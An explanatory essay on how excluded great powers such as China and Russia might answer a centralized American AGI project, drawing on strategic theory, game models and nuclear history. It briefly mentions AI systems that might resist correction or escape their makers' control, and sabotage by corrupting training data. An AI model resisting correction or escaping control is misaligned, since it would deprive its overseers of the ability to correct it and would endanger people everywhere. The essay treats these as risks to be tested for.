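# How Excluded Great Powers Might Respond to a National or Consortium AGI Project

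## What is a centralized AGI project, and who would be left out of it?

A centralized AGI project is a single effort, led by one government or by several together, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. No state is publicly known to run one. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, lead the field and compete with each other. Since about 2024, a number of analysts and one official American body have argued that the United States should gather this work into one programme, alone or with allies, much as it did with nuclear physics in the Manhattan Project. Some want to beat China, while others think a project without close competitors could take more care.

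Either way, some powerful states would be left out. China, for example, has AI laboratories, an intelligence service and nuclear weapons. It could build a rival project, steal from the American one, sabotage it, threaten it, bargain for a share or wait. No great power has had to choose among these responses to an AGI project, so the evidence on how one would choose comes from strategic theory, models and wargames, older cases (above all nuclear weapons), and what governments are already doing about AI.

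### The terms

AGI is defined by its breadth. A system that could do the work of both a tax lawyer and a chip designer at least as well as they do would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not, even if it beat every living player. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that could finish in a month research that would take a national laboratory twenty years.

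A national AGI project is a single government-led effort to build AGI that concentrates a country's chips, researchers and secrets. The United States would have one if it moved the best research teams from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to one guarded site, gave them the companies' computing power and put a federal official in charge. A government that only buys AI from those companies or regulates them does not have a national project. If the United States, Britain and Japan owned the site together, and a treaty divided the votes and benefits among them, the project would be a consortium.

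The lead is the number of months the nearest competitor would need to reach the leader's present capability. If an American laboratory reaches some level in June and the best Chinese laboratory gets there in December, the American lead in June was six months. Nobody can measure a lead while it lasts, because the rival has not caught up yet, so governments have to act on estimates. A lead can also disappear overnight if a rival copies the model weights, the file of numbers that training produces, because the rival then has the same model.

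### Why one project might be safer than several

The safety argument for centralizing starts from the risk that a developer who delays a model to test it will be overtaken. Suppose a developer wants six months to test a new model for dangerous abilities and for signs that it would resist correction, and its closest competitor is two months behind. If the developer stops to test, the competitor overtakes it four months before the tests end, perhaps with a model that nobody has tested. The developer has then lost its lead without making the world safer. Every laboratory in the race can reason this way, even if all its staff would prefer to go slower.

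Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of another American company and ten months ahead of the nearest foreign laboratory. A merged American project could spend six months on tests and still be four months ahead. The merger would remove the domestic rival that was setting the pace, though it would not slow the foreign laboratory. Merging might also lengthen the lead, because the companies would no longer split their chips among training runs that largely duplicate each other. These figures are invented, but the argument requires only that the lead over foreign competitors be larger than the lead over domestic ones.

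Theft of model weights can also reduce a country's lead. If five companies each hold a model near the frontier, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance per year of losing its weights to a foreign intelligence service, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A single project with the same defences would have a 10 percent risk, and state funding and counterintelligence should lower it further. One project would attract more spies than one company does, but its chance of losing its weights would have to be about four times a single company's to cancel the advantage.

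A single project would also be easier to halt, because a president or a governing board could stop the work with one order. Its head would have no domestic rivals to cite as an excuse for a shortcut, whereas the managers of five companies with separate safety policies can each point to the other four.

Domestic critics of the argument worry about putting so much power in so few hands. But the argument's most vulnerable assumption is that a foreign rival would carry on as before, as in the example with the ten-month lead. If the rival doubles its spending when it learns of the merger, steals the weights in the third month, or threatens the data centre, the lead shrinks, leaving less time for testing.

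### The proposals

The best-known official proposal draws little on this reasoning. It came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of economic relations with China. All twelve commissioners approved the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give the project's supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of lower-rated and ordinary ones. They gave no specific investment strategies, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan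 Project-style AI initiative*, and the recommendation does not mention testing.

The programme's definition of AGI and its place beside measures against China both affect how it looks from outside. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is much closer to superintelligence. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on China's open AI models published in March, repeats the definition. A few paragraphs below the AGI programme, the same list calls for a government task force to find ways of limiting China's access to advanced technologies and its development of them, so a reader in Beijing would see that the commissioners meant to leave China out.

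Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would take a leading role in AGI development by about 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave superintelligence to start-ups once they understood it. He expected something like a defence contract or a joint venture between the companies and the state, with the core researchers in a secure facility. He also thought that a lead of a year or two over China would make development safer by leaving room to slow down at the dangerous moments, while a lead of a month or two would leave none.

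Supporters of a consortium accept much of the case for a single project but object to a single owner. They generally want several states to fund the project, supply its chips and staff, sit on its board and share what it produces. They hope this would pool more resources, restrain any one government and frighten fewer outsiders. Most versions start with the United States and its allies, which would leave China and Russia out at first.

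### Where things stand in late 2026

The American government has since launched several programmes with large names. By the definition above, none of them is a centralized AGI project.

The Genesis Mission comes closest in rhetoric to a centralized AGI project. President Trump started it with an executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. He told the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform and train AI models on it for research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. It is a national, government-led AI programme, but its purpose is to speed up science. The companies that build the most capable general models keep their own researchers, chips and secrets, even where they work with the department.

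The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, leaves AI companies in charge of themselves instead of bringing them into a single project. Trump signed it with six technology companies, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: technical safeguards inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no common government auditor or single method of testing. Each company will therefore arrange its own checks, which is close to what advocates of a single project want to end.

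Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, who runs the American intelligence agencies and earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is a task force and will not work as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Clayton has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role.

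Little is publicly known about the force's resources. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* noted that the White House had released no detailed information, and its account of the reported charter mentions no budget. Clayton's vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Among other things, they are to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Officials said that industry would remain the main manager of risk, and the charter refers to improving federal responses under existing authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The force can continue past its 120 days or hand its functions to a permanent agency. If it grows into something larger,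 that is the most likely route, though nobody has announced such a plan.

Later news does not change this conclusion. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own, which will coordinate law enforcement, including cases against foreign states that misuse AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI production. Radio Free Asia's summary of the report's 30 recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), includes security reviews for Chinese open-weight models and new conditions on chip exports, but does not mention a Manhattan Project for AGI. In early December officials met the AI companies again. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the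 companies had promised to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and that the independent oversight committee should meet by 31 January 2027.

A classified project would leave few traces in any of this, as foreign intelligence services know. *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. An American document on "super intelligence" may now concern a chatbot at a benefits office, so foreign analysts can no longer use the term as one of the more obvious signs of a real project.

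### Who stands outside, and what they fear

An excluded power is a major state with no share in the project's control, benefits or inner knowledge. A purely American project would exclude China and Russia, and also India, France, Britain and Japan unless Washington offered them something. An ally might be only partly excluded, receiving the finished system's medical discoveries but no vote on its use. China is the hard case because its companies are strong enough that American commissioners worry about the spread of Chinese models in the United States, and because a national AGI project would add to its existing exclusion. Washington already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, although not consistently. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026,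 that none had shipped by then, and that members of both parties in Congress now want tighter controls.

What would they fear from it? If the project simply failed to produce AGI, very little. They would fear its success, because the owner might then be able to design weapons, break into networks and do research faster than everyone else combined. At the extreme it would have a decisive strategic advantage, superiority so great that it could impose its will on all other states, nuclear powers included. Whether AI could really cancel out a nuclear arsenal is in dispute, and an outsider that waits for the answer may learn it too late to act. American promises of restraint would not settle the matter either. Nobody could enforce them once the advantage existed, a difficulty that political scientists call a commitment problem. (Some strategists think that this fear would keep the peace, because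 rivals would threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance; they call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.)

The other fear is that the project builds a system its own makers cannot control. The damage would not be confined to the United States, and China would suffer it without having had a say in the tests or seen the results. Outsiders can take limited comfort from American statements in 2026. Clayton argues for speed on safety grounds, saying that whoever is first can best deal with the risks, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". According to iDNES.cz, Trump does not share the worry that AI could escape human control and rejects any brake on its development.

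Better testing makes an uncontrolled AI less likely, but it also makes the project more likely to produce an AI that can be used to dominate other countries. An American official who convinces Beijing that the project is safe may therefore leave it more alarmed than before. A government that mainly feared domination would want the project slowed, shared or stopped, while one that mainly feared an uncontrolled AI might even prefer the Americans to have a longer lead, provided it believed they would spend the extra months on tests.

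## What can an excluded power do, and when does each response make sense?

A government excluded from an AGI project can respond in eight broad ways. It can acquiesce, bargain for entry, hedge with other weapons, build a counterproject, steal, sabotage covertly, attack openly, or threaten an attack that it would rather not carry out. It can also combine these, for example by asking for a seat on the project's board while its hackers try to steal the model weights.

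Strategists have paid most attention to the more violent responses. The typology of responses in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* concentrates on preventive action, the steps a state might take to undermine an opponent's AI development. But a government would attack only if its less violent options looked worse, so those options matter even if one cares only about the risk of war.

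### From waiting to attacking

An excluded power can acquiesce, letting the project go ahead and adapting to the results. In an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at RAND, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower". It would let the Americans reach AGI first, collect their research through espionage, and count on putting the technology to better use. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. A national project would weaken that doubt, giving China less reason to acquiesce.

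Another RAND paper describes the competition over AI as a pentathlon, with separate races to develop AGI, draw military power from AI, spread it through the economy, dominate the world's AI ecosystem and manage the risks. A state with good prospects in the other four has less reason to panic over the race to AGI. Waiting therefore suits a government that expects AGI's benefits to come slowly, through factories and offices, but it would be a terrible choice if the winner could disarm everyone else within months.

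Bargaining for entry means asking for votes, access or limits on what the project may build, and giving something in return. China could offer researchers, rare earths or a promise not to interfere with the data centres. These offers are worth most while the project still needs help or fears interference, so a state that intends to bargain should do it early.

Hedging with other weapons means preparing for the project to succeed. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the same collection that decoys, randomised movements, isolated control systems and alternative means of delivery would let a well-run nuclear force retaliate even against an opponent with AGI. A state can hedge without knowing how close the project is to success, and without interfering with anything on American soil. But submarines take years to build, and they protect only against force. They would not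 stop the project from making a country poor by comparison, or help against an AI that had escaped its makers.

A counterproject needs chips, electricity, researchers and a rival whose lead is small enough to close. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that a counterproject could keep the peace, because China would have less reason to risk an attack if it thought it might win the race. But the race would have to be so close that neither side had time to spare for tests.

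Theft leaves the project running and may go unnoticed for a long time. It costs less than any other response except waiting, and governments already do it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM, argues that intelligence officers need little justification to spy on a rival's AI development, since spying is their job, and that cyber commands need little justification to develop attacks on data centres. A thief still needs computing power to run what it steals, and more to improve it.

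Covert sabotage and open attack can have the same target. Mueller counts laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power lines and the models themselves as possible targets, along with the people who work on them or invest in them. The two methods differ in how soon the victim can identify the attacker. A saboteur might corrupt training data so that a model underperforms for no obvious reason, or wreck a cooling system in a way that looks like bad maintenance. The damage has to be modest, because large damage draws investigators. Sabotage therefore suits a state that wants to delay its rival by a few months, perhaps so that its own project can catch up.

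An open attack makes sense only for a government that thinks delaying the project is worth a war, or that expects to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, expecting the war to stay small because neither side would want a full nuclear exchange.

A threat succeeds when the state making it never has to carry it out. The other side must know what would happen and what would trigger it, and both are difficult to convey with AI. If a saboteur describes the flaw he means to exploit, the Americans can repair it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises the objection that there is no obvious threshold for launching an attack, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks,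 Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*, relies on such threats.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

War and sabotage waste things that the two states could have divided between them, so there should always be some bargain that both prefer to a fight. Fearon started from this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and asked why states fight anyway. One of his answers was that they hide their real strength, because bluffing can win them a better deal. Another was the commitment problem, which Robert Powell developed further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

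Suppose, for illustration, that the United States and China are dividing influence worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking all of it, and each would lose 10 in the war whoever won. Each could therefore expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. An equal split would give each of them 50, so both should prefer to settle.

Now suppose that within a year an American AGI project will raise the American chance of winning a war to 95 percent. By then 90 of the 100 will be left, and a war would bring China 0.05 × 90 − 10 = −5.5, which is worse than getting nothing. China would then have to accept whatever terms Washington set, and it can foresee this. The most the Americans can give China before the shift is the first year's 10. China fights because it can expect 40 from fighting now.

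The Americans would gladly promise to keep paying 50, since that would leave them better off than a war, and they might mean it. But no court could hold them to the promise a year later, when they would lose nothing by breaking it and a different president might be in office.

Powell traced the problem to shifts of power that are both large and fast, and the same example shows why. If the project raised the American chance of winning only to 55 percent, a later war would still be worth 0.45 × 90 − 10 = 30.5 to China, so Washington would have to leave it at least that much. Adding all of the first year's 10 would give China 40.5, slightly more than it expects from fighting now, and the two could strike a deal without either having to trust the other.

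The excluded power also has a commitment problem, because it could promise to behave in return for a seat inside the project, then copy the weights and leave. A workable arrangement would have to give each side something the other could not easily take back.

An AGI project differs from this example in two ways, both of which make an attack less attractive. First, war in the example settles the division for ten years, whereas a country can rebuild a data centre. An attack would only delay the project, and the attacker would then face a more hostile owner. The second difference is nuclear weapons. Thirty years after his original article, Fearon writes in Kreps and colleagues that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a nuclear state, because that state could respond to a threat over any sufficiently important matter by creating a nuclear risk of its own. If he is right, the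 shift is closer to 55 percent than to 95, and his older theory predicts a bargain.

### When an attack pays

A simple inequality shows what the decision to attack depends on. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the terms. An attack pays if

s × p × D > C

where s is the chance that the attack works, p is the chance that the project would otherwise bring domination, D is the loss to the excluded power if it does, and C is the expected cost of retaliation.

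Suppose advisers in Beijing put D at 100, s at 0.3 and C at 10. If they think the project has a 20 percent chance of bringing domination (p = 0.2), then s × p × D is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, which is less than C, and they advise against an attack. If they think the chance is 50 percent, the product is 15 and they advise in favour. The two cases differ only in p, which is the advisers' opinion about a machine that nobody has built. The break-even point is p = 1/3.

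This is why Mueller holds that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than the facts about it. Fearon's argument may be correct and still fail to reassure a general who has not read it or does not believe it. Katzke and Futerman think p should be high only if the new system brings a sudden leap in military capability and undermines nuclear deterrence. If capability grew gradually, rivals could keep up. They also point out that some American advocates give rivals cause for alarm. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese analyst can cite that public statement to support a high p.

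Over time, s falls and p rises. Early on, the project is easy to disrupt but few people believe in it, so s might be 0.5 and p only 0.1, which gives 5. In the middle, with s at 0.4 and p at 0.5, the result is 20. Near the end, p may be 0.9, but once the model exists in several copies, destroying the training site achieves little. With s at 0.05, the result is 4.5. If C is still 10, an attack would make sense only in the middle period, and nobody outside the project could be sure when that period began or ended. RAND's typology points to a similar ambiguity, in that uncertainty about AGI might increase the pressure for preventive action but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot gauge.

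The inequality also shows why attacks are hard to deter when the attacker has little to lose. Suppose a hacking operation has only a 5 percent chance of working and the attackers expect to get away with it, so that C is 0.5. Even with p at 0.2, the left side is 1 and the operation is worthwhile. Mueller makes the same point about defences in general, arguing that even a tiny chance of success makes an attack worth trying if the attacker has almost nothing to lose.

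Defenders can change each of the terms. Hardened buildings, hidden sites and spare capacity lower s. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises Washington to make the AI ecosystem more resilient instead of trying to win an all-out race. But Katzke and Futerman warn that extreme security would probably mean extreme concentration, which would leave a country's AI development more vulnerable to a single military attack. Merging projects to protect the weights from theft could therefore raise s for a missile strike.

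Threats of retaliation raise C only to the extent that the victim can identify the attacker. If retaliation would do the attacker 20 units of harm and the Americans have a 50 percent chance of correctly blaming the attacker, C is 10. If they have a 10 percent chance, C is 2, and the break-even value of p falls from 33 percent to about 7 percent. Better forensic work on cyberattacks may therefore deter more than a larger arsenal would. Trade and shared technology also raise C because an attacker would lose them.

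To lower p, the project's owners could accept limits on its military uses and let outsiders verify compliance. The excluded power can also lower p on its own by hedging, since a nuclear force that would survive an AGI-assisted strike makes domination less likely. D depends on what the owner could do with its superiority. Mueller lists four capabilities that advocates expect from AGI: irresistible military and cyber power, defences that could stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. A rival that feared only the economic growth would put D far lower than one that feared all four, and a guaranteed share of the benefits might lower it further.

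These calculations compare an attack with doing nothing, but the excluded power has other options, such as theft. Take the case in which p is 0.5 and an attack yields 15 − 10 = 5. Suppose that theft has a 40 percent chance of success, costs 2, and removes the danger completely when it works. It yields 0.4 × 50 − 2 = 18, so the excluded power steals instead of attacking. If better security cuts the chance of success to 10 percent, theft yields only 3, and attacking becomes the better choice. Katzke and Futerman describe the same dilemma qualitatively. Rivals that can spy on the project may keep pace with it, and rivals that cannot may intervene by force.

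### What the game models assume

The inequality treats the behavior of the project's owner as fixed. Game-theoretic models let both sides choose, and three recent ones reach quite different conclusions, largely because they use different payoffs.

Katzke and Futerman's game is a trust dilemma in which each state either holds back from building superintelligence or races to build it. If both hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state that held back gets 0. (The printed table swaps the last two figures, but the text makes the order clear.) Each state does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which is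 why Katzke and Futerman believe that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

The result depends on the payoff of 2 for a lone winner. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they think even the winner of a race would probably suffer war, loss of control or the collapse of its own democracy. Anyone who thinks a lone winner would do very well would set the payoff above 10. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

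Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, do not choose between these two games in advance. Their model has two identical countries, each of which develops AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them gets there first. It receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, and a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay c, the shared cost of a more dangerous AGI. Accelerating is then the best choice regardless of the rival whenever

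(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3 (figures chosen only for this example), the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff at shared costs of 10 and 30.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, its rival is cautious | 66 | 46 |
| It is cautious, its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
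| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival (66 instead of 60) and also against an accelerating one (50 instead of 34). Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, though mutual caution would have given them 60. When c is 30, a country no longer gains by accelerating against a cautious rival, so mutual caution becomes stable. Mutual acceleration remains stable too, so even a government that is very frightened of AGI will accelerate if it expects its rival to.

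This last result is a problem for a centralized project, because it implies that an excluded power would start a counterproject even if it was well behind. In the model, one country's acceleration is enough to impose the full cost on both. Once an American project was visibly racing, a second racer would add no danger and would improve its own chance of being first, if only slightly. In reality, counterprojects cost money, and two reckless projects are probably more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed shared cost among the model's limitations, along with the assumption that the countries are identical. Both limitations matter a lot for predicting what a lagging outsider would do. They also note that a laggard might profit from the leader's work. If following were better than leading, as a fast follower bets, B would exceed A and the incentive to race would disappear.

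In a second version, Abraham and colleagues let the countries collect interim returns until AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. When c is 10, the temptation to race exceeds the cost by 6. If each round has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI, mutual caution is stable as long as a cautious country earns about 0.7 more per round than it would by racing alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it must earn 6 more. So cooperation becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, even if no country's values change. It is also far from clear that caution would earn more in the interim, since a country with faster AI companies would usually expect to sell more.

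Neither game allows a state to interfere with its rival's project, but Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) does. It begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, yet the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes the accumulated risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

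The opening result follows from the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Sabotage is dominant only if a state gains from it whether or not the other side sabotages too, and with only one round there is no later chance to retaliate, so C in the inequality is too small to matter. The one-round model would not fit an American president who could trace sabotage to Beijing and answer it. In Root's analysis, repetition makes matters worse, which is more surprising because the prospect of later punishment is the standard reason for expecting rivals to cooperate. That prospect has little force if the next round may be the last. Abraham and colleagues show that punishment can sustain caution when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and caution yields more in the meantime.

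In all three models, fear of a catastrophe that would hit everyone makes cooperation easier. The models differ on how well a lone winner would fare and on whether a state can hurt its rival's project without suffering consequences. More game theory will not settle either question, because the first depends mostly on what AGI can do to a nuclear power and the second on how quickly investigators can trace an attack.

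### Why Russia would choose differently from China

All three models are designed for the United States and a competitor of roughly equal strength, which in practice means China. Russia is also an excluded power, with a nuclear arsenal about as large as the American one, but it has far less computing power than the United States or China. Katzke and Futerman name both China and Russia as nuclear-armed adversaries that would see an American superintelligence project as an existential threat, but they name only China as a country that might build a competing system.

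Russia has fewer useful responses than China. It could announce a counterproject, but it could not expect to win a race. Stolen weights would help it less than they would help China, because it has fewer chips to run them and fewer still to train a successor. It could rely on Chinese models, many of which are free to download, but then it would depend on Beijing instead of Washington. It also has little to bargain with that an AGI project needs, apart from a promise not to harm the project.

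The remaining option is to hedge, as Russia has done before. In March 2018 President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone as answers to American missile defences, which were nowhere near able to stop a full Russian strike. If Russia reacted this way to a distant threat to its deterrent, it would probably respond similarly to a project whose supporters talked of neutralising nuclear weapons.

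Russia could also use sabotage and threats, and the cost term may be lower for Russia than for China. A Chinese attack on American data centres would invite attacks on China's own and endanger a trade relationship that both economies rely on. Russia has fewer AI facilities to lose and is already under heavy Western sanctions. If that reduced C from 10 to 6 in the earlier example, an attack would become worthwhile at p = 0.2 instead of one third. Katzke and Futerman also note that Russian military planners have recently raised the idea of limited nuclear strikes. This does not make a Russian attack likely, since Russia would still have much to lose in a war with the United States, but it is a reason to deter Russia as well as China.

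China and Russia would probably want different things from a negotiation, too. China might want access to chips or a share in the research, since it could use them. Russia might care more about a limit, with inspections, on using AI to track its submarines and mobile missiles.

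## What did excluded powers do after the Manhattan Project?

People who want a national AGI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The Soviet Union, which never had a share in that project, tested its own bomb in 1949. Britain had a share but lost it after the war, and tested its own bomb in 1952. China tested one in 1964, after the Soviet Union had stopped helping it build a bomb.

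Each excluded government might have wanted a bomb anyway, in which case exclusion changed only how, or how fast, it got one. These cases may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that exclusion leads to counterprojects.

### The Soviet Union

Soviet physicists knew about fission as early as anyone, but the German invasion of June 1941 stopped their research. In 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. That September Stalin let the research resume to find out whether a bomb was feasible, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

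Spies in Britain and America soon supplied the details. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, read their reports but could not reveal them to his staff. According to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) account of the historian David Holloway's research, Kurchatov instead proposed promising lines of work and dropped suggestions in seminars, and his physicists then did the research themselves.

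Yet the Soviet leaders were in no hurry, even when the Americans were about to test a bomb in New Mexico. A KGB officer later explained that Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's security chief, distrusted the reports of his own agents. The Soviets also could not obtain enough uranium to copy the reactor the Americans had built in Chicago, according to an article in The New York Review of Books.

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin about the successful test. One Russian historian claimed to have overheard Stalin ordering a faster programme in response, but the article that reports this gives it little weight because the historian's book is full of errors. Stalin certainly reacted to the American bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. On 20 August he set up a Special Committee to turn the research into a high-priority industrial effort.

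Holloway (1994), in *Stalin and the bomb*, the standard archival history, dates the Soviet crash programme to Hiroshima because it proved that a bomb could be built. Hiroshima also showed Stalin the weapon's strategic importance, as Publishers Weekly's review of the book points out. If proof of feasibility mattered more, any convincing demonstration of AGI would set off a counterproject, however friendly its owner, but if fear mattered more, the owner's behaviour could affect how rivals respond.

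The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Weeks earlier, the CIA had called mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. The bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, which Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, had passed to Moscow. Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved, but a common estimate is one or two years. If that is right, the Soviets would have beaten the CIA's most probable date even without spies.

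In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before anyone used it, and they refused. Some historians regard this as a missed chance. Others doubt that telling him would have mattered, since Stalin already knew about it and would hardly have trusted a rival to keep the weapon for him. The doubters have the better case, because Moscow also rejected the Baruch Plan, the American offer of international control in 1946, although its terms were far from generous. Exclusion therefore did little to cause the Soviet programme, which became urgent because of Hiroshima and used a stolen design for its first bomb.

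### Britain

British scientists worked at Los Alamos, and in September 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 (usually called the McMahon Act) ended most of that collaboration.

The law's history is a good example of the commitment problem, and it involved little hostility to Britain. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress spent nearly a year on drafts and rejected an earlier bill because it gave the military too much control. McMahon's first version allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries, as the historian Andrew Brown notes, but the final one made passing on "restricted data" punishable by death. Britain lost its access because a new president and a Congress preoccupied with a domestic dispute did not feel bound by Roosevelt's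 secret promise, which most members of Congress knew nothing about.

Brown's chronology shows, however, that by September 1945, eleven months before Truman signed the Act, Britain had made contingency plans to produce plutonium. The first postwar item in the British Academy's list of cabinet papers is even earlier, a memorandum on the bomb that Clement Attlee, the new prime minister, wrote on 28 August 1945. That November Churchill, now in opposition, told Parliament he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. *What's the Context?* (Bennett, 2022), a government historian's account, cites Peter Hennessy's judgement that an "atomic bias" ran through all the deliberations of the ministers in charge.

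A special committee of six British ministers formally decided to build a bomb on 8 January 1947, at its only meeting. Brown links the timing to the lack of any prospect of agreement at the United Nations and to the McMahon Act, which had displaced the wartime agreements. The government was already leaning towards a bomb, and because exclusion had ruled out a joint programme, it had to build one alone.

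National pride also played a part. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, reportedly insisted, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* treats the British bomb as more a political weapon than a military one, and observes that every government since has wanted to acquire, keep or renew the status it conferred. If so, even a generous supply of American information would not have satisfied ministers. But an official who was present recalled that Bevin had just come from a bruising encounter with the American secretary of state, so it is hard to separate his pride from his resentment at being shut out.

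The British scientists took their wartime experience home. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, learned in May 1947 that he was to lead the weapon programme. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, one of his first steps was to write a description of the American implosion bomb. Britain tested its own on 3 October 1952. After Britain also tested hydrogen bombs, the United States resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958, so the counterproject helped Britain regain the access it had lost.

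Canada had also been a wartime partner, with a reactor laboratory and uranium, and the same American law shut it out, but it did not build a bomb. Exclusion seems to have led to a national bomb project only where a government already thought of its country as a great power that needed one.

### China

The best evidence on China comes from *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with people involved. It finds that Mao wanted a bomb well before the Soviets withdrew their help. In early 1950 Stalin showed him a film of the Soviet test and indicated that Soviet weapons could protect China, but Mao came away more determined not to depend on them.

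Nikita Khrushchev tried the same argument in October 1954, telling Mao that China should spend its money on economic development because the Soviet Union already protected it. He then offered a small research reactor but no help with weapons. On 15 January 1955, during a crisis over Taiwan in which the United States had threatened to use nuclear weapons, the Chinese leadership approved a weapons programme. Mao told the meeting that China would succeed with Soviet help and could also succeed without it.

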